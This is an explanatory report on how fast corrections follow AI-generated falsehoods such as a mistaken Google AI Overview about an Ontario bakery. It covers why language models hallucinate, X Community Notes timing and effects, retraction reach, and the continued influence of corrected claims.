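# How quickly corrections follow AI-generated falsehoods once they spread

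## What counts as a correction, and how is its speed measured?

An AI-generated falsehood is a false statement that an AI model produces and that becomes public, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. In July 2026, people who searched Google for Anna Mae's, a bakery and restaurant in Millbank, Ontario, could read that it would close on July 31, though it had no such plans. Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with its search results, had mixed it up with a bakery of the same name in Illinois. CTV News reported that customers were already asking staff about the closure when the owner, Amanda Herrfort, received a screenshot of the summary on July 18. She typed a complaint into Google's AI chatbot, which returned an apology and a promise of a fix, and the search result later appeared to be right. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade site, she also ran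 an online campaign against the rumour, but people still emailed, called and walked in to ask.

A correction is any public act that replaces, labels, withdraws or rebuts a false statement. The bakery case had two corrections, which had different readers. Google's new summary replaced the false one, and Herrfort's campaign rebutted it. The chatbot's promise was not a correction because only Herrfort could see it. Neither news account establishes that the complaint caused the summary to change.

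The claim that the bakery had closed was also a hallucination, a plausible but false output that a model produces when nobody has asked for a falsehood. A fake news story that a propagandist asks a model to write is an AI-generated falsehood but not a hallucination. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao (2025) argues that hallucinations differ from human misinformation because a model produces them without a belief or motive. They also often have no identifiable author, and Shao suspects that people challenge them less for that reason, though this still needs testing.

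### How a model produces a false answer

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large set of numbers. During training, the developer adjusts these numbers to make the model better at predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. The weights contain no list of facts that an editor could amend. To answer from its weights, the model computes how likely each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. No step in this process checks whether the result is true. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a review of the technology, the most basic reason for hallucination is that training rewards plausible continuations, which need not be true. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* gives ChatGPT users much the same warning. The weights also contain no information about events after the training cutoff, the date at which the developer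 stopped collecting text.

Models get grammar and spelling right because these follow patterns that recur constantly in the training text, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model of the time for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper proves that a model fitted to text will make some errors of this kind even if the text contains none. The model's probabilities can be used to sort statements into valid and invalid ones, and the proof shows that the model's error rate in writing must be at least roughly twice the error rate of this sorting. For facts without a pattern, this implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

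That bound applies to the raw model, before the developer trains it further to be useful. Further training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests developers use to compare models discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so a model tuned to do well on these tests learns to guess.

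Many products use retrieval, which means the system looks up web pages or documents when a question is asked and adds passages from them to the model's input, usually out of the user's sight. The model then answers from the question and the passages together. Retrieval supplies recent facts but can also introduce errors. The page may be about a different Anna Mae's, or it may be a joke. In Shao's example, an AI Overview in February 2025 presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The model may also add something that isn't in any of the pages. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of Google's summaries, found that the cited sources did not support one claim in nine, as Petrova (2026) reports in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*. This is not an error rate, because an unsupported claim can still be true.

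When retrieved passages contradict what is stored in a model's weights, its answer can follow either. *PRISM* (2026), a study of where hallucinations come from, describes cases in which strongly learned associations overrode correct evidence in the input, and others in which the model followed misleading text because its own knowledge was weak or went unused. The study infers this from attention maps, which show how heavily the model weighted each word of the input and are only indirect evidence of a cause. Whether an error is in the weights or in a retrieved page matters for corrections because it determines what the company has to change.

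### Three routes to the public

Each private chatbot answer reaches one reader, who may notice a mistake, but only the company can change what the next person gets. For false statements about people, OpenAI accepts requests from anyone, with or without an account. On its help page, *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, it asks for links to the chats, reasons and proof of identity, and warns that it cannot investigate disputed facts itself. Under its privacy policy, OpenAI will weigh a request against the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". If the request succeeds, later users no longer see the statement, but the procedure has no step for telling people who have already read it and does not change other websites or search engines. A model may also give a different wrong answer each time, as with Kalai's three birthdays, so there may be no single statement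 to correct.

AI search summaries and posts by automated accounts are public, and they can appear without anyone having read them first. The operator can replace or remove them, and outsiders can rebut them elsewhere, complain or sue. AFP's *X's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, US officials say* (2024) reports that five US states sent Elon Musk an open letter in August 2024 asking for a fix to the chatbot on X, his social media platform, after it spread false election information. Users of X can also attach a Community Note, a written correction that appears under a post once raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Anyone who views the post after that sees the note too. A corrected search summary reaches people who saw the error only if they search again, and someone who has read that a restaurant is closing has little reason to.

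The harm can be complete before anyone corrects the falsehood. The OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026) records that the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert and then sued Google after an AI Overview falsely identified the musician as a sex offender. Courts have begun to settle who must act. On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction to a publishing house that an AI Overview had wrongly linked to subscription scams. Under German law, an ordinary search engine is liable for other people's pages only after someone notifies it of a manifest infringement. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) explains that the Munich court treated the summary as Google's own statement and so held the company directly liable. A related case can still be appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, but if the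 Munich court's view survives, an operator's responsibility will no longer begin with the first complaint. The ruling changes little for a small business such as a village bakery because, as PPC Land points out, an injunction would cost more than the harm.

The remaining route is through human publications, such as a newspaper article, court filing or scientific paper whose author pasted in model output without checking it. A typical case is the hallucinated citation, a reference to a work that does not exist. These publications have named people to contact and established ways of correcting errors. In journals, the strongest of these is retraction, the formal withdrawal of a paper. *The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis* examined 884 retraction notices for many kinds of error in clinical and translational research. The notices listed authors as retracting the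 paper in 58% of cases, editors in 43% and publishers in 16%, with some listing more than one. Readers who saved a paper before its retraction will probably miss the notice, which appears on the journal's page.

### The timeline and the four measures

A corrected falsehood passes through five events: publication, detection, decision, visible correction and the removal of copies. The person who detects the error, such as a customer or a reader, often cannot fix it. Whoever controls the statement must then decide whether to correct it, and they may refuse or disagree among themselves; in 65 of the 884 retractions, at least one author objected. Even if they decide to correct it, readers may not be able to see the correction. *A systematic review of ENT retractions*, which covers 225 retracted papers on ear, nose and throat medicine, found both a linked notice and a "retracted" watermark on the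 paper in only 44.4% of cases. Another 22.2% had a linked notice but no watermark, so a downloaded copy would not show that the paper had been retracted.

Correction lag is the time from the falsehood's publication to the moment its correction is visible to the public. It can't be measured for the bakery, because no public record shows when the summary first appeared. Herrfort saw the screenshot on July 18 and had apparently settled the matter by July 23, when CBC News published its report, so the repair came at most five days after the owner's discovery. But customers had been asking before then. The starting point can be unclear for journal articles too. *Continued use of retracted papers*, an analysis of 7,766 retractions in biomedicine, includes eleven papers with a retraction date a year before their publication date, probably because they had appeared online ahead of the printed issue.

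The share of exposure before the correction is the portion of a falsehood's total views that came before the correction was visible. Lag alone does not show this share, because after the same one-hour delay a falsehood may have received nearly all its views on a fast-moving platform but almost none on a page that gets two visitors a month.

Reach is the share of people exposed to the falsehood who also see the correction. Measuring it requires data on whether the same people saw both, which platforms rarely reveal, so studies use substitutes. In *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024) counted posts about false election stories and found that 1.2% of them linked to a fact-check. That figure is a share of posts and does not measure what share of readers saw a fact-check.

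Residual copies are copies of the falsehood that stay available after the original is corrected, such as screenshots, reposts, saved papers and pages that quoted the error. Any count of them is a minimum, because whoever is counting can't see private copies.

### How much a late correction can prevent

Lag and exposure are connected by simple arithmetic if views die away at a steady rate. Suppose the number of new views per hour halves every h hours. From any moment onward, the rest of the post's life is then a scaled-down copy of the whole. After T hours the rate has halved T/h times, so the share of all views still to come is

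2^(−T/h)

A correction can affect only the views still to come. If it cuts those views by a fraction r, it prevents r × 2^(−T/h) of the total. For example, suppose a hypothetical post's viewing rate halves every 6 hours (h = 6) and the correction comes after 12 hours (T = 12). The rate has then halved twice, so 25% of the views are still to come, and a correction that halves them prevents 12.5% of the total. The table shows the results for the same post with other lags.

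| Correction lag | Views before the correction | Views still to come | Total views prevented if later views halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 6 hours | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 12 hours | 75% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 24 hours | 93.75% | 6.25% | about 3.1% |

If views have a half-life of six hours, every six hours of delay halves the number of views a correction can still prevent. A correction at 12 hours that stops all later views prevents 25% of total views, the same as a correction at 6 hours that stops only half of them. The six-hour half-life and 50% reduction are invented, but they are close to measured values. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) reports a half-life of 5.75 hours for reposts on X and an average reduction of 62% in later reposts after a note.

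Real view counts don't halve at regular intervals. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, found that new views peaked on average 72 seconds after posting and then dropped steeply, with a tail that fades more slowly than steady halving would. A late correction can therefore help somewhat more readers than the formula predicts, and more still if a post revives after weeks. The formula may not fit search summaries and chatbot answers at all, because people see them whenever they ask the question. If the question stays equally popular, a correction on day ten still protects everyone who asks on day eleven.

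### Why average lags mislead

Many correction times are short, but a few are very long. Those few can raise the mean considerably, so the median better describes the typical corrected error. Among the ear, nose and throat papers, the median time to retraction was one year and the longest was 29 years. The half-lives of tweets are skewed in the same way. Pfeffer and colleagues report a median of 79.5 minutes and a mean of 131.6 minutes for the same posts.

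Average correction times can also be misleadingly short for recent errors, because the slowest corrections have not happened yet. In *Retractions in cancer research*, papers from 2005 to 2014 took 2.3 years on average to be retracted, compared with 7.3 years for those from 1995 to 2004 and almost 24 years for older ones. Some of this drop may reflect faster retraction, but the survey's search took place in 2015, when a paper from 2010 could not yet have a lag of more than about five years. The limit is even tighter for chatbots. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so at the end of 2026 none of its errors can show a correction lag much above four years, even if some stay uncorrected for much longer.

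An error that nobody ever corrects has no lag, so the average leaves it out. Wack and colleagues started with 135 false, misleading or unsubstantiated stories from the 2022 US midterm elections and searched for fact-checks of each. Starting with a list of fact-checks would have hidden the uncorrected stories. Only 63 stories (47%) had a fact-check, with a median delay of four days. There is no median delay for all 135, because more than half never got a fact-check. The uncorrected share can be even larger. The Straits Times, in *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), reports that 93.1% of the false midterm claims in one sample from X had no note. Even these counts leave out errors that nobody has noticed.

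The share of all known errors corrected within a fixed time is a sounder measure, because it includes uncorrected errors in the total. For 32% of the 63 fact-checked stories, the fact-check took more than a week to appear. That leaves about 43 stories fact-checked within a week, or roughly a third of all 135 stories.

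## How soon do corrections appear under false posts on social media?

X is one of the few platforms that let outsiders measure how quickly corrections appear. It publishes its Community Notes with their ratings and every change in their status, so researchers can calculate, to the minute, how long after a post its note became visible. The records cover all kinds of false posts, so they provide a baseline for AI-generated ones.

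In 2018 Vosoughi, Roy and Aral found that false stories on Twitter, now X, set off larger and longer chains of reposts than true ones. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) report in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* that a later analysis of the same data found no difference in shape between true and false chains of equal size. Professional fact-checkers have usually taken days to respond. For the 2022 midterm stories, Wack and colleagues found a median of four days.

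### How a note gets onto a post

X accepts contributors who have had an account for six months, have a verified phone number and have not recently broken its rules. According to Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément (2024), in *Collaboratively Adding Context to Social Media Posts Reduces the Sharing of False News*, newcomers start by rating other people's notes and may write their own once X finds those ratings useful. Notes are short and preferably link to a good source. At first only other contributors can see them.

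Most of the typical delay passes before anyone has written a note. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) examined 30,791 English notes on health posts, up to August 2025. The first note came a median of 10.4 hours after the post, and for one post in ten it took more than 49 hours.

Other contributors then rate the note, which has the status "Needs More Ratings" until enough of them have done so. In the health sample, the first verdict (helpful or not helpful) came a median of 7.2 hours after the note, but the slowest tenth of verdicts took more than 76 hours.

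A majority of helpful ratings is not enough, because a large group of like-minded users could then push through any note they agreed with. X's algorithm looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, give the formula with which it predicts each rating:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is raters' general tendency to find notes helpful, and i_u is the individual rater's leniency. The terms f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoint, which the algorithm infers from the ratings. The note's score is i_n, which measures how helpful people find the note beyond what leniency and shared viewpoint explain.

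Suppose a helpful rating counts as 1, an unhelpful one counts as 0, and μ is 0.5. Suppose also that all raters are equally lenient and split evenly into two camps, at −1 and +1 on the viewpoint scale. If only one camp likes a note, the viewpoint term adds half a point to μ for that camp and subtracts half a point for the other. This accounts for every rating, so the note's score stays at 0. If both camps like the note, viewpoint can't explain the ratings, and the score rises to about 0.5. X displays notes that score 0.40 or more, so it would show only the note that both camps like.

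X never displays most notes. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs counted 437,396 notes up to mid-2024, of which X displayed 10%. Of the health notes, 87.9% never left "Needs More Ratings", and fewer than one in ten reached helpful status. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA) analysed 1.76 million notes in July 2025 and found that the published share of English notes fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025, while the share with no ratings rose from 8% for 2024 to 17% by early 2025. Both changes may be partly an artefact, because DDIA downloaded the data in mid-March 2025, when the newest notes had had little time to collect ratings. DDIA also criticises X for not disclosing the threshold for agreement, although the algorithm is open source and Renault and colleagues report the 0.40 cut-off.

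A visible note can later disappear, because X keeps updating its score as ratings come in. This happened to 30.2% of the displayed notes that Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs examined. The number of ratings jumps when a note becomes public. Contributors who share the note writer's outlook add support, while those with the opposite outlook increasingly vote it down. Notes on political and health posts, and on posts by influential accounts, are more likely to disappear.

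Some people who post false claims rally their followers against the notes that correct them. *The trust-consensus paradox* (De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), an analysis for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), describes an influencer with more than 100,000 followers who had called Hurricane Milton a "manufactured weather event" and asked followers to vote down the note on the post. Unhelpful ratings surged within an hour, and the note later disappeared. Correction lag measures only the time until a note first appears, so it does not show whether the note later disappears.

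### Why the reported delays range from hours to weeks

The published delays differ partly because researchers measure between different events. ISD measured the time from when a post was published to when its note became visible, using English posts from March 2024 to March 2025 that carried a note. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, measured the same interval for English posts from October 2022 to June 2024. DDIA measured only from when a contributor submitted the note. Its founder, Braga (2025), describes the figure in *DDIA Public Comment to the Meta Oversight Board on Community-Driven Content Moderation* as the average time "from submission to publication".

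| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Health post | First note written | Median 10.4 hours |
| Wu and colleagues | First note written | First verdict, helpful or not | Median 7.2 hours |
| Renault and colleagues | Post | Note visible | Median 14.3 hours |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, noted posts | Post | Note visible | Median 15.6 hours |
| Chuai and colleagues | Post | Note visible | Median 18.1 hours, mean 62.9 hours |
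| De la Fuente and colleagues, hurricane posts | Post | Note visible | Median 46 hours |
| DDIA | Note submitted | Note published "in a definite way" | Mean 14 days |

For posts that received a visible note, the typical correction lag was therefore about 14 to 18 hours. Wu and colleagues give a median total of 17.6 hours for the health sample, which equals the sum of the medians for its two stages. Medians don't strictly add up, and some of the verdicts were "not helpful", so this figure matches the other studies only roughly.

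It is doubtful that notes have become slower. ISD suggests they may have, because its figure of 15.6 hours exceeds the 14.3 hours from 2023, but the 18.1-hour median comes from a period that includes 2023. The choice of posts could easily account for a difference of a few hours in either direction. It also affects the mean. Renault and colleagues report a mean of 15.5 hours, barely above their median, while the larger study's mean of 62.9 hours reflects some very late notes that the smaller study probably left out. For the rating stage alone, the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* gives a newer median of 6.3 hours to a verdict for notes written by people.

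For the hurricane sample, ISD first picked 50 widely seen posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which struck the United States in autumn 2024, and then checked whether each had a note. Only 10% did, so the 46-hour median is based on about five posts, and a few different posts could have changed it greatly. The low coverage is a firmer finding than the median. The 50 posts had more than 111 million views in total, and about 45 showed no correction, although contributors had proposed notes for half of those. ISD used the same method for false claims about the identity of the man who shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, and just over 20% of those 50 posts had a note.

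DDIA's average of 14 days is down from more than 100 days in 2022, but it is still many times the other figures, even though DDIA starts counting later. One reason is that it is a mean, while most of the others are medians. Another may be what DDIA means by "in a definite way". According to X's guide, which a contributor quotes in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), X locks a note's status after two weeks. If DDIA counted up to the lock, its average would be near 14 days however fast the raters were. This is conjecture, but the medians show that most noted posts got their note in less than two weeks.

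Braga uses the 14 days to argue that notes come too late for viral falsehoods. The much shorter medians support the same conclusion. Posts with notes in the study by Chuai and colleagues had received half of their first 36 hours' reposts after 6.25 hours, and only 13.5% of helpful notes were visible within 5.75 hours. In November 2025, X responded to such criticism by announcing a pilot of a new way to combine ratings (*Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board*, 2025). Nearly all the delays in the table predate that change.

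### What a note does to later reposts

Reposts of almost any post dwindle within a day, so a drop after a note appears is weak evidence that the note caused it. Three studies estimate how posts would have spread without a note by looking at posts for which contributors had proposed one that never became visible.

Renault and colleagues compared, hour by hour, 575 posts whose notes scored just above the threshold for display with 711 whose notes scored just below it. A post whose note scores 0.41 should closely resemble one whose note scores 0.39, except that readers can see only the first note. They found that a visible note cut later reposts by 49.1%. When they instead paired posts that had spread almost identically before the note, the reduction was 52.4%. The first comparison is persuasive because the scores are so close, but it leaves out the notes on which raters agreed most.

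Slaughter and colleagues followed 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, of which 6,757 received a visible note. They compared each noted post with a synthetic control, a weighted average of unnoted posts whose views, likes, replies and reposts had followed the same course until the note appeared. They estimated that over the next 48 hours, a note reduced new reposts by 46.1%, likes by 44.1%, replies by 21.9% and views by 13.5%. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour earlier, and found no effect in that hour.

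In the largest study, Chuai and colleagues examined 237,180 posts, 36,082 of which had visible notes. They matched posts that had notes with posts that didn't but had similar authors, topics and tone, then compared how reposts changed in each group. This difference-in-differences design assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel paths without the notes. Later reposts fell by 61.2%. The reduction was 36.3% in the first hour after the note and grew to 67.4% by the twelfth.

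Much of the gap between 46% and 61% comes from when the data were collected. According to the preprint of the large study, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, notes reduced later reposts by about 25% in the first month after X opened the feature to the US public and by about 70% after 21 months. For March to June 2023, when Slaughter and colleagues collected their data, the preprint's monthly estimates lie between 45.6% and 55.2%. This agreement matters because it is between two separate teams, whereas Renault and both co-authors also worked on the large study. In 2023, Chuai and others found no significant drop in engagement, but Renault and colleagues object that this analysis compared final totals and did not follow posts before and after the note.

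The reduction comes from users' own choices, since X does not rank a post lower for having a note. Users still see the post but are less willing to share it, which probably also explains why views fell so much less than reposts. Reposts fell by 68.2% among people who had never interacted with the author, compared with 58.6% among people who had. Notes therefore reduce reposts somewhat less when the author is a politician or celebrity with a loyal following.

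Some users respond by deleting the post. Renault and colleagues found that users had deleted 15.8% of posts whose notes were just above the threshold and 8.6% of posts whose notes were just below it. Deletion stops the original from spreading, but it also removes the note, so people who saw the post earlier can no longer find the correction there.

### How a strong effect becomes a small one

Slaughter and colleagues estimate that notes cut a post's reposts by 46.1% after the note appeared, but by only 11.6% over the post's whole life. Dividing the second figure by the first shows that about a quarter of the reposts were still to come when the average note appeared. Notes reduced lifetime views by only 5.5%, or about 160,000 out of 2.89 million views per post.

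The same division works for notes of different speeds. The last column below is calculated from the other two percentages.

| Time from post to note | Fall in later reposts | Fall in all reposts | Share of reposts still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 28% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 11% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | about 2% |

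Late notes prevent fewer reposts because fewer are still to come and the note discourages a smaller proportion of them. A note added after 47 hours can even renew interest in the post. Posts noted that late gained 13.6% more new views and 27% more new replies than their synthetic controls, though they gained fewer new likes and reposts.

The exposure formula from the previous section, r × 2^(−T/h), gives a similar result for the large study. With a reduction of 61.2% (r = 0.612), a half-life of 6.25 hours (h) and the median lag of 18.1 hours (T), about 13% of reposts are still to come when the note appears, and it prevents about 8% of the total. Chuai and colleagues estimate a median reduction of 10.1% and a mean of 14.9% over the first 36 hours. The mean is higher because early notes prevent a much larger share of reposts. For example, if two posts receive notes after 6.25 and 30 hours,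 an average lag of about 18.1 hours, the formula gives reductions of about 31% and 2%, which average more than 16%.

Renault and colleagues put the total reduction at 16% to 21%. They point out that notes tend to arrive sooner on widely seen posts, which gives those posts more weight in the overall total. The large study shows the same pattern. It estimates that the average noted post received 1,792 reposts and would have received 2,222 without the note, a drop of 19%. Averaging each post's percentage drop instead gives 14.9%. The two teams' estimates, roughly 12% to 21%, are therefore closer than they first appear.

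Faster notes could prevent far more reposts. Chuai and colleagues calculate that total reposts would have fallen by 52.3% if every note in the large study had appeared two hours after the post. For notes appearing after 24 hours, they could no longer detect a significant reduction.

These totals cover only posts that received a note, so the effect across all false posts must be smaller. In the hurricane sample, a tenth of the posts had a note, which typically appeared after 46 hours. In the data of Slaughter and colleagues, notes that appeared after 23 to 47 hours reduced a post's reposts by 4.3%. If the hurricane posts were equally popular and notes had the same effect on them, the notes would have prevented about 0.4% of reposts across the sample.

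### Posts made with AI

The three studies of spread do not separate AI-made posts from others. The closest result is from Slaughter and colleagues, who compared posts by the reasons contributors tick when they propose a note. They found some of the largest reductions in reposts where the stated concern was altered media, such as a doctored photograph or video. This category would often include AI-generated images, but it would also include pictures edited by hand and leave out false text. The result is exploratory, and posts with altered media may differ from others in ways the analysis did not separate out, so it does not establish that notes work better because the media are fake.

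Notes seem to work somewhat better on posts with pictures or video in general. Slaughter and colleagues found that later reposts fell by 50.7% for posts with a single image, 45.6% for those with a single video and 37.9% for text alone. In their results section, Chuai and colleagues report a weaker effect for posts with media, but in their discussion they report a stronger one. The figures in their preprint, 64.4% with media and 53.9% without, support the discussion.

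X now automatically attaches an existing note to other posts that contain the same picture, so an AI image doesn't need a new note each time someone posts it again. A false written claim is harder to match this way, and a language model can reword it for every post.

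## Do corrections reach the people who saw the falsehood, and do they change their minds?

A correction can change a reader's mind only if the reader sees it. Most experiments don't measure whether people would come across the correction on their own, because the researchers show it to them. To measure reach, researchers would have to follow the same people through their ordinary reading, which few researchers can do.

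### Few readers find the matching fact-check

Guess, Nyhan and Reifler (2020), in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election*, studied the web browsing of 2,525 people on a panel run by the survey firm YouGov from October 7 to November 14, 2016. Panel members had agreed to install software that recorded the pages they opened on their laptop or desktop computers. The researchers checked each person's browsing for visits to 490 untrustworthy websites and to four fact-checkers: PolitiFact, FactCheck.org, Snopes and the Washington Post's Fact Checker.

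In data weighted to represent American adults, 44.3% had opened at least one article on an untrustworthy site, and 18.6% had both done so and read a fact-check on any subject. The figures imply that about 42% of visitors to untrustworthy sites had read a fact-check, compared with about 12% of other adults. People who read a lot of ordinary news also tended to read more from untrustworthy sites, which makes this difference less surprising.

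The fact-checks people read were almost never about the articles they had read. Of 111 people who opened an article that a fact-checker had rebutted, three (2.7%) read the rebuttal. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from under 1% to about 8%. Readers rarely looked for more information. They went to Google within the next few pages after 2.0% of visits to untrustworthy sites, compared with 4.0% of visits to hard news sites.

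Some of the 111 people may have come across the correction elsewhere, since the analysis did not cover phones, Facebook feeds, television or conversation. But the 2.7% excludes readers of articles that no fact-checker had rebutted, who had no fact-check to see.

A Community Note appears under the post it corrects, so readers don't have to look for it, but people who saw the post before the note was added may never see the correction. Estimates of later and lifetime views by Slaughter and colleagues imply that about 41% of a post's views came after the average note appeared. This is a share of views, not people, but it indicates that a visible note has far greater reach than a fact-check on a separate website.

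### Retractions arrive after the audience has left

Scientific papers leave a longer record. *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers* (Peng, Romero and Horvát, 2022) compared each of 3,851 retracted papers with five others from the same journal that had similar publication dates, numbers of authors and author citations. It used data from the company Altmetric to track every paper's mentions over time on social media, in the news, on blogs and in reference works such as Wikipedia.

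In their first six months, the retracted papers received more mentions than the comparison papers on all four types of platform. On Twitter, this held even after the researchers removed tweets that criticised the papers. In the two months before retraction, 80.2% of the papers had no mentions, and in the last month 93.6% had none. Mentions rose again afterwards, but mostly in posts about the retraction itself. Peng and colleagues conclude that retraction does little to limit the spread of a flawed finding online, because the finding has mostly stopped spreading by then.

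Posts about a retraction are also corrections, and they may reach some of the people who saw the original article. Altmetric counts posts, not readers, so it can't show how many of those people saw the posts. In *Media and social media attention to retracted articles according to Altmetric*, Serghiou, Marton and Ioannidis (2021) compared the attention received by 3,097 retracted articles and their retraction notices. Overall, the article was no more likely than its notice to have received the greater attention. Of the 168 articles that had become popular, 156 received more attention than their notices, and ten of the notices received none.

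Part of that imbalance follows from the selection, since articles picked for their high scores will usually outscore those they are compared with. It still matters, because popular articles have many readers to correct. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) found that retractions of highly cited papers attracted more attention than other retractions, and that citations of those papers afterwards fell further behind those of comparable papers. A famous paper's retraction therefore gets more attention than other retractions, but still much less than the paper itself did.

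Copies of a false claim can also keep spreading after the retraction notice. Serghiou and colleagues describe a retracted article on branding school lunches that received four uncritical tweets before its retraction and 743 after. All but one of the 743 were retweets of the same one-sentence claim that stickers make children choose fruit over cookies.

### People keep reasoning from a corrected claim

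Even a perfectly convincing fact-check would have corrected only three of the 111 readers in 2016. For people who do see a correction, the main obstacle is the continued influence effect, the tendency to keep reasoning from a claim despite knowing it has been corrected.

The classic demonstration is Johnson and Seifert's experiment with a fictional warehouse fire. In tasks of this type, participants read 10 to 15 short statements about an unfolding event (*Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*). An early statement attributes the fire to carelessly stored flammable liquids. In the usual comparison, described in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, one group later reads that flammable liquids did not cause the fire, another reads no correction, and a third never reads about the liquids at all. Everyone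 then answers questions such as "what could have caused the explosions?"

People who read the correction typically mention the liquids less often than those who did not, but more often than those who never heard of them. Forgetting cannot fully explain this, because it also happens among people who remember the correction. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that a bare denial leaves a gap in the story, which people need another explanation to fill. The rumour about Anna Mae's is easy to correct in this respect, because Google had confused Anna Mae's with a bakery of the same name in Illinois. When a model has invented something, there may be no such explanation to give.

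A meta-analysis by Walter and Tukachinsky (2019) found that corrections reduce the influence of a false claim but do not fully erase it, as summarized in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025). How well corrections work depends on how coherent the message is, how well it fits the audience's worldview, how often people have seen the claim, when the correction comes and how credible its source is.

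The effect may be less dependable for false claims about a person, like the one that lost Ashley MacIsaac a concert. In three experiments in *Did he or didn't he?*, participants read 27 statements about a man called John, which for some included the claim that he had an affair with his best friend's wife. Some later read a retraction. The evidence was mixed on whether the retracted claim still affected their impression of John.

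### Why short corrections had small effects in three countries

On most platforms, the most likely correction is a short comment from another user. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, tested such comments in March 2021 on 1,000 people in each of Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Each participant rated nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. One group saw the posts alone, a second saw a short debunking comment under four of the false posts, and a third saw the same comments with a link to a news organisation's fact-check. The belief scale ran from 0 (not at all accurate) to 3 (very accurate). The first column of figures below is each reported fall divided by its reported percentage.

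| Country | Belief without a correction | Fall with a comment | Fall with a comment and link |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | about 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Brazil | about 1.4 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| India | about 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Only the largest of these falls, in India with a link, was statistically significant. The links made no significant difference in any country or in the three combined. Altay and colleagues suggest that participants in the United Kingdom believed so little of the misinformation that a correction could hardly lower their belief further.

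The explanation is plausible because British participants started below "not very accurate" on average. But it cannot explain the results in the other two countries, where belief started near the middle of the scale and still barely changed. The quality of the correction probably also matters, since the comments were short and participants could not open the links. The differences between countries were also too small to be statistically reliable, and participants in each country saw different posts.

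If most readers never believed a false story, the average change in belief across the whole group can be small even if the correction persuaded everyone who did believe it.

### Most of the effect fades within weeks

Researchers often measure belief within minutes of a correction. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (Chae, Groeling and Song, 2026) instead reports two panel experiments, which question the same people more than once, with 6,983 participants in total. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned* describes the material used. The first experiment used real claims about politicians such as Adam Schiff and Nikki Haley, some true and some false, which PolitiFact had checked. The fact-checks changed participants' beliefs immediately, but most of the change had disappeared when they rated the claims again two weeks later.

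The second experiment used two misleading claims, one about Donald Trump cutting Medicare and the other about Kamala Harris defunding the police. This time Chae and colleagues varied the delay as part of the experimental treatment, and found that the effect weakened after about five to seven days. Some participants, chosen at random, also received reminders to reconsider whether the claims were accurate, and these participants were more likely to retain the correction for up to two weeks.

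A plain-language summary, *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), attributes the fading less to forgetting than to the correction no longer being "top of mind". The reminders' success fits this explanation, because a prompt to consider accuracy would do little for someone who had completely forgotten the facts. But their success does not prove the explanation, since a prompt might also lead people to look the claim up.

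*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reviews several other experiments, whose results differ on how long corrections last. Fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom still had a detectable effect after two weeks, while the effects of COVID-19 fact-checks in the United States, Great Britain and Canada disappeared within weeks. The two-week result conflicts less with the findings of Chae and colleagues than it seems to, because a large experiment can detect an effect that has lost most of its strength.

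The effects of conversations with a chatbot may last as long as those of written fact-checks. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026), talking with a language model weakened people's belief in financial misconceptions they already held, and the change was still there 10 days later. On average, people became neutral about the misconception rather than rejecting it.

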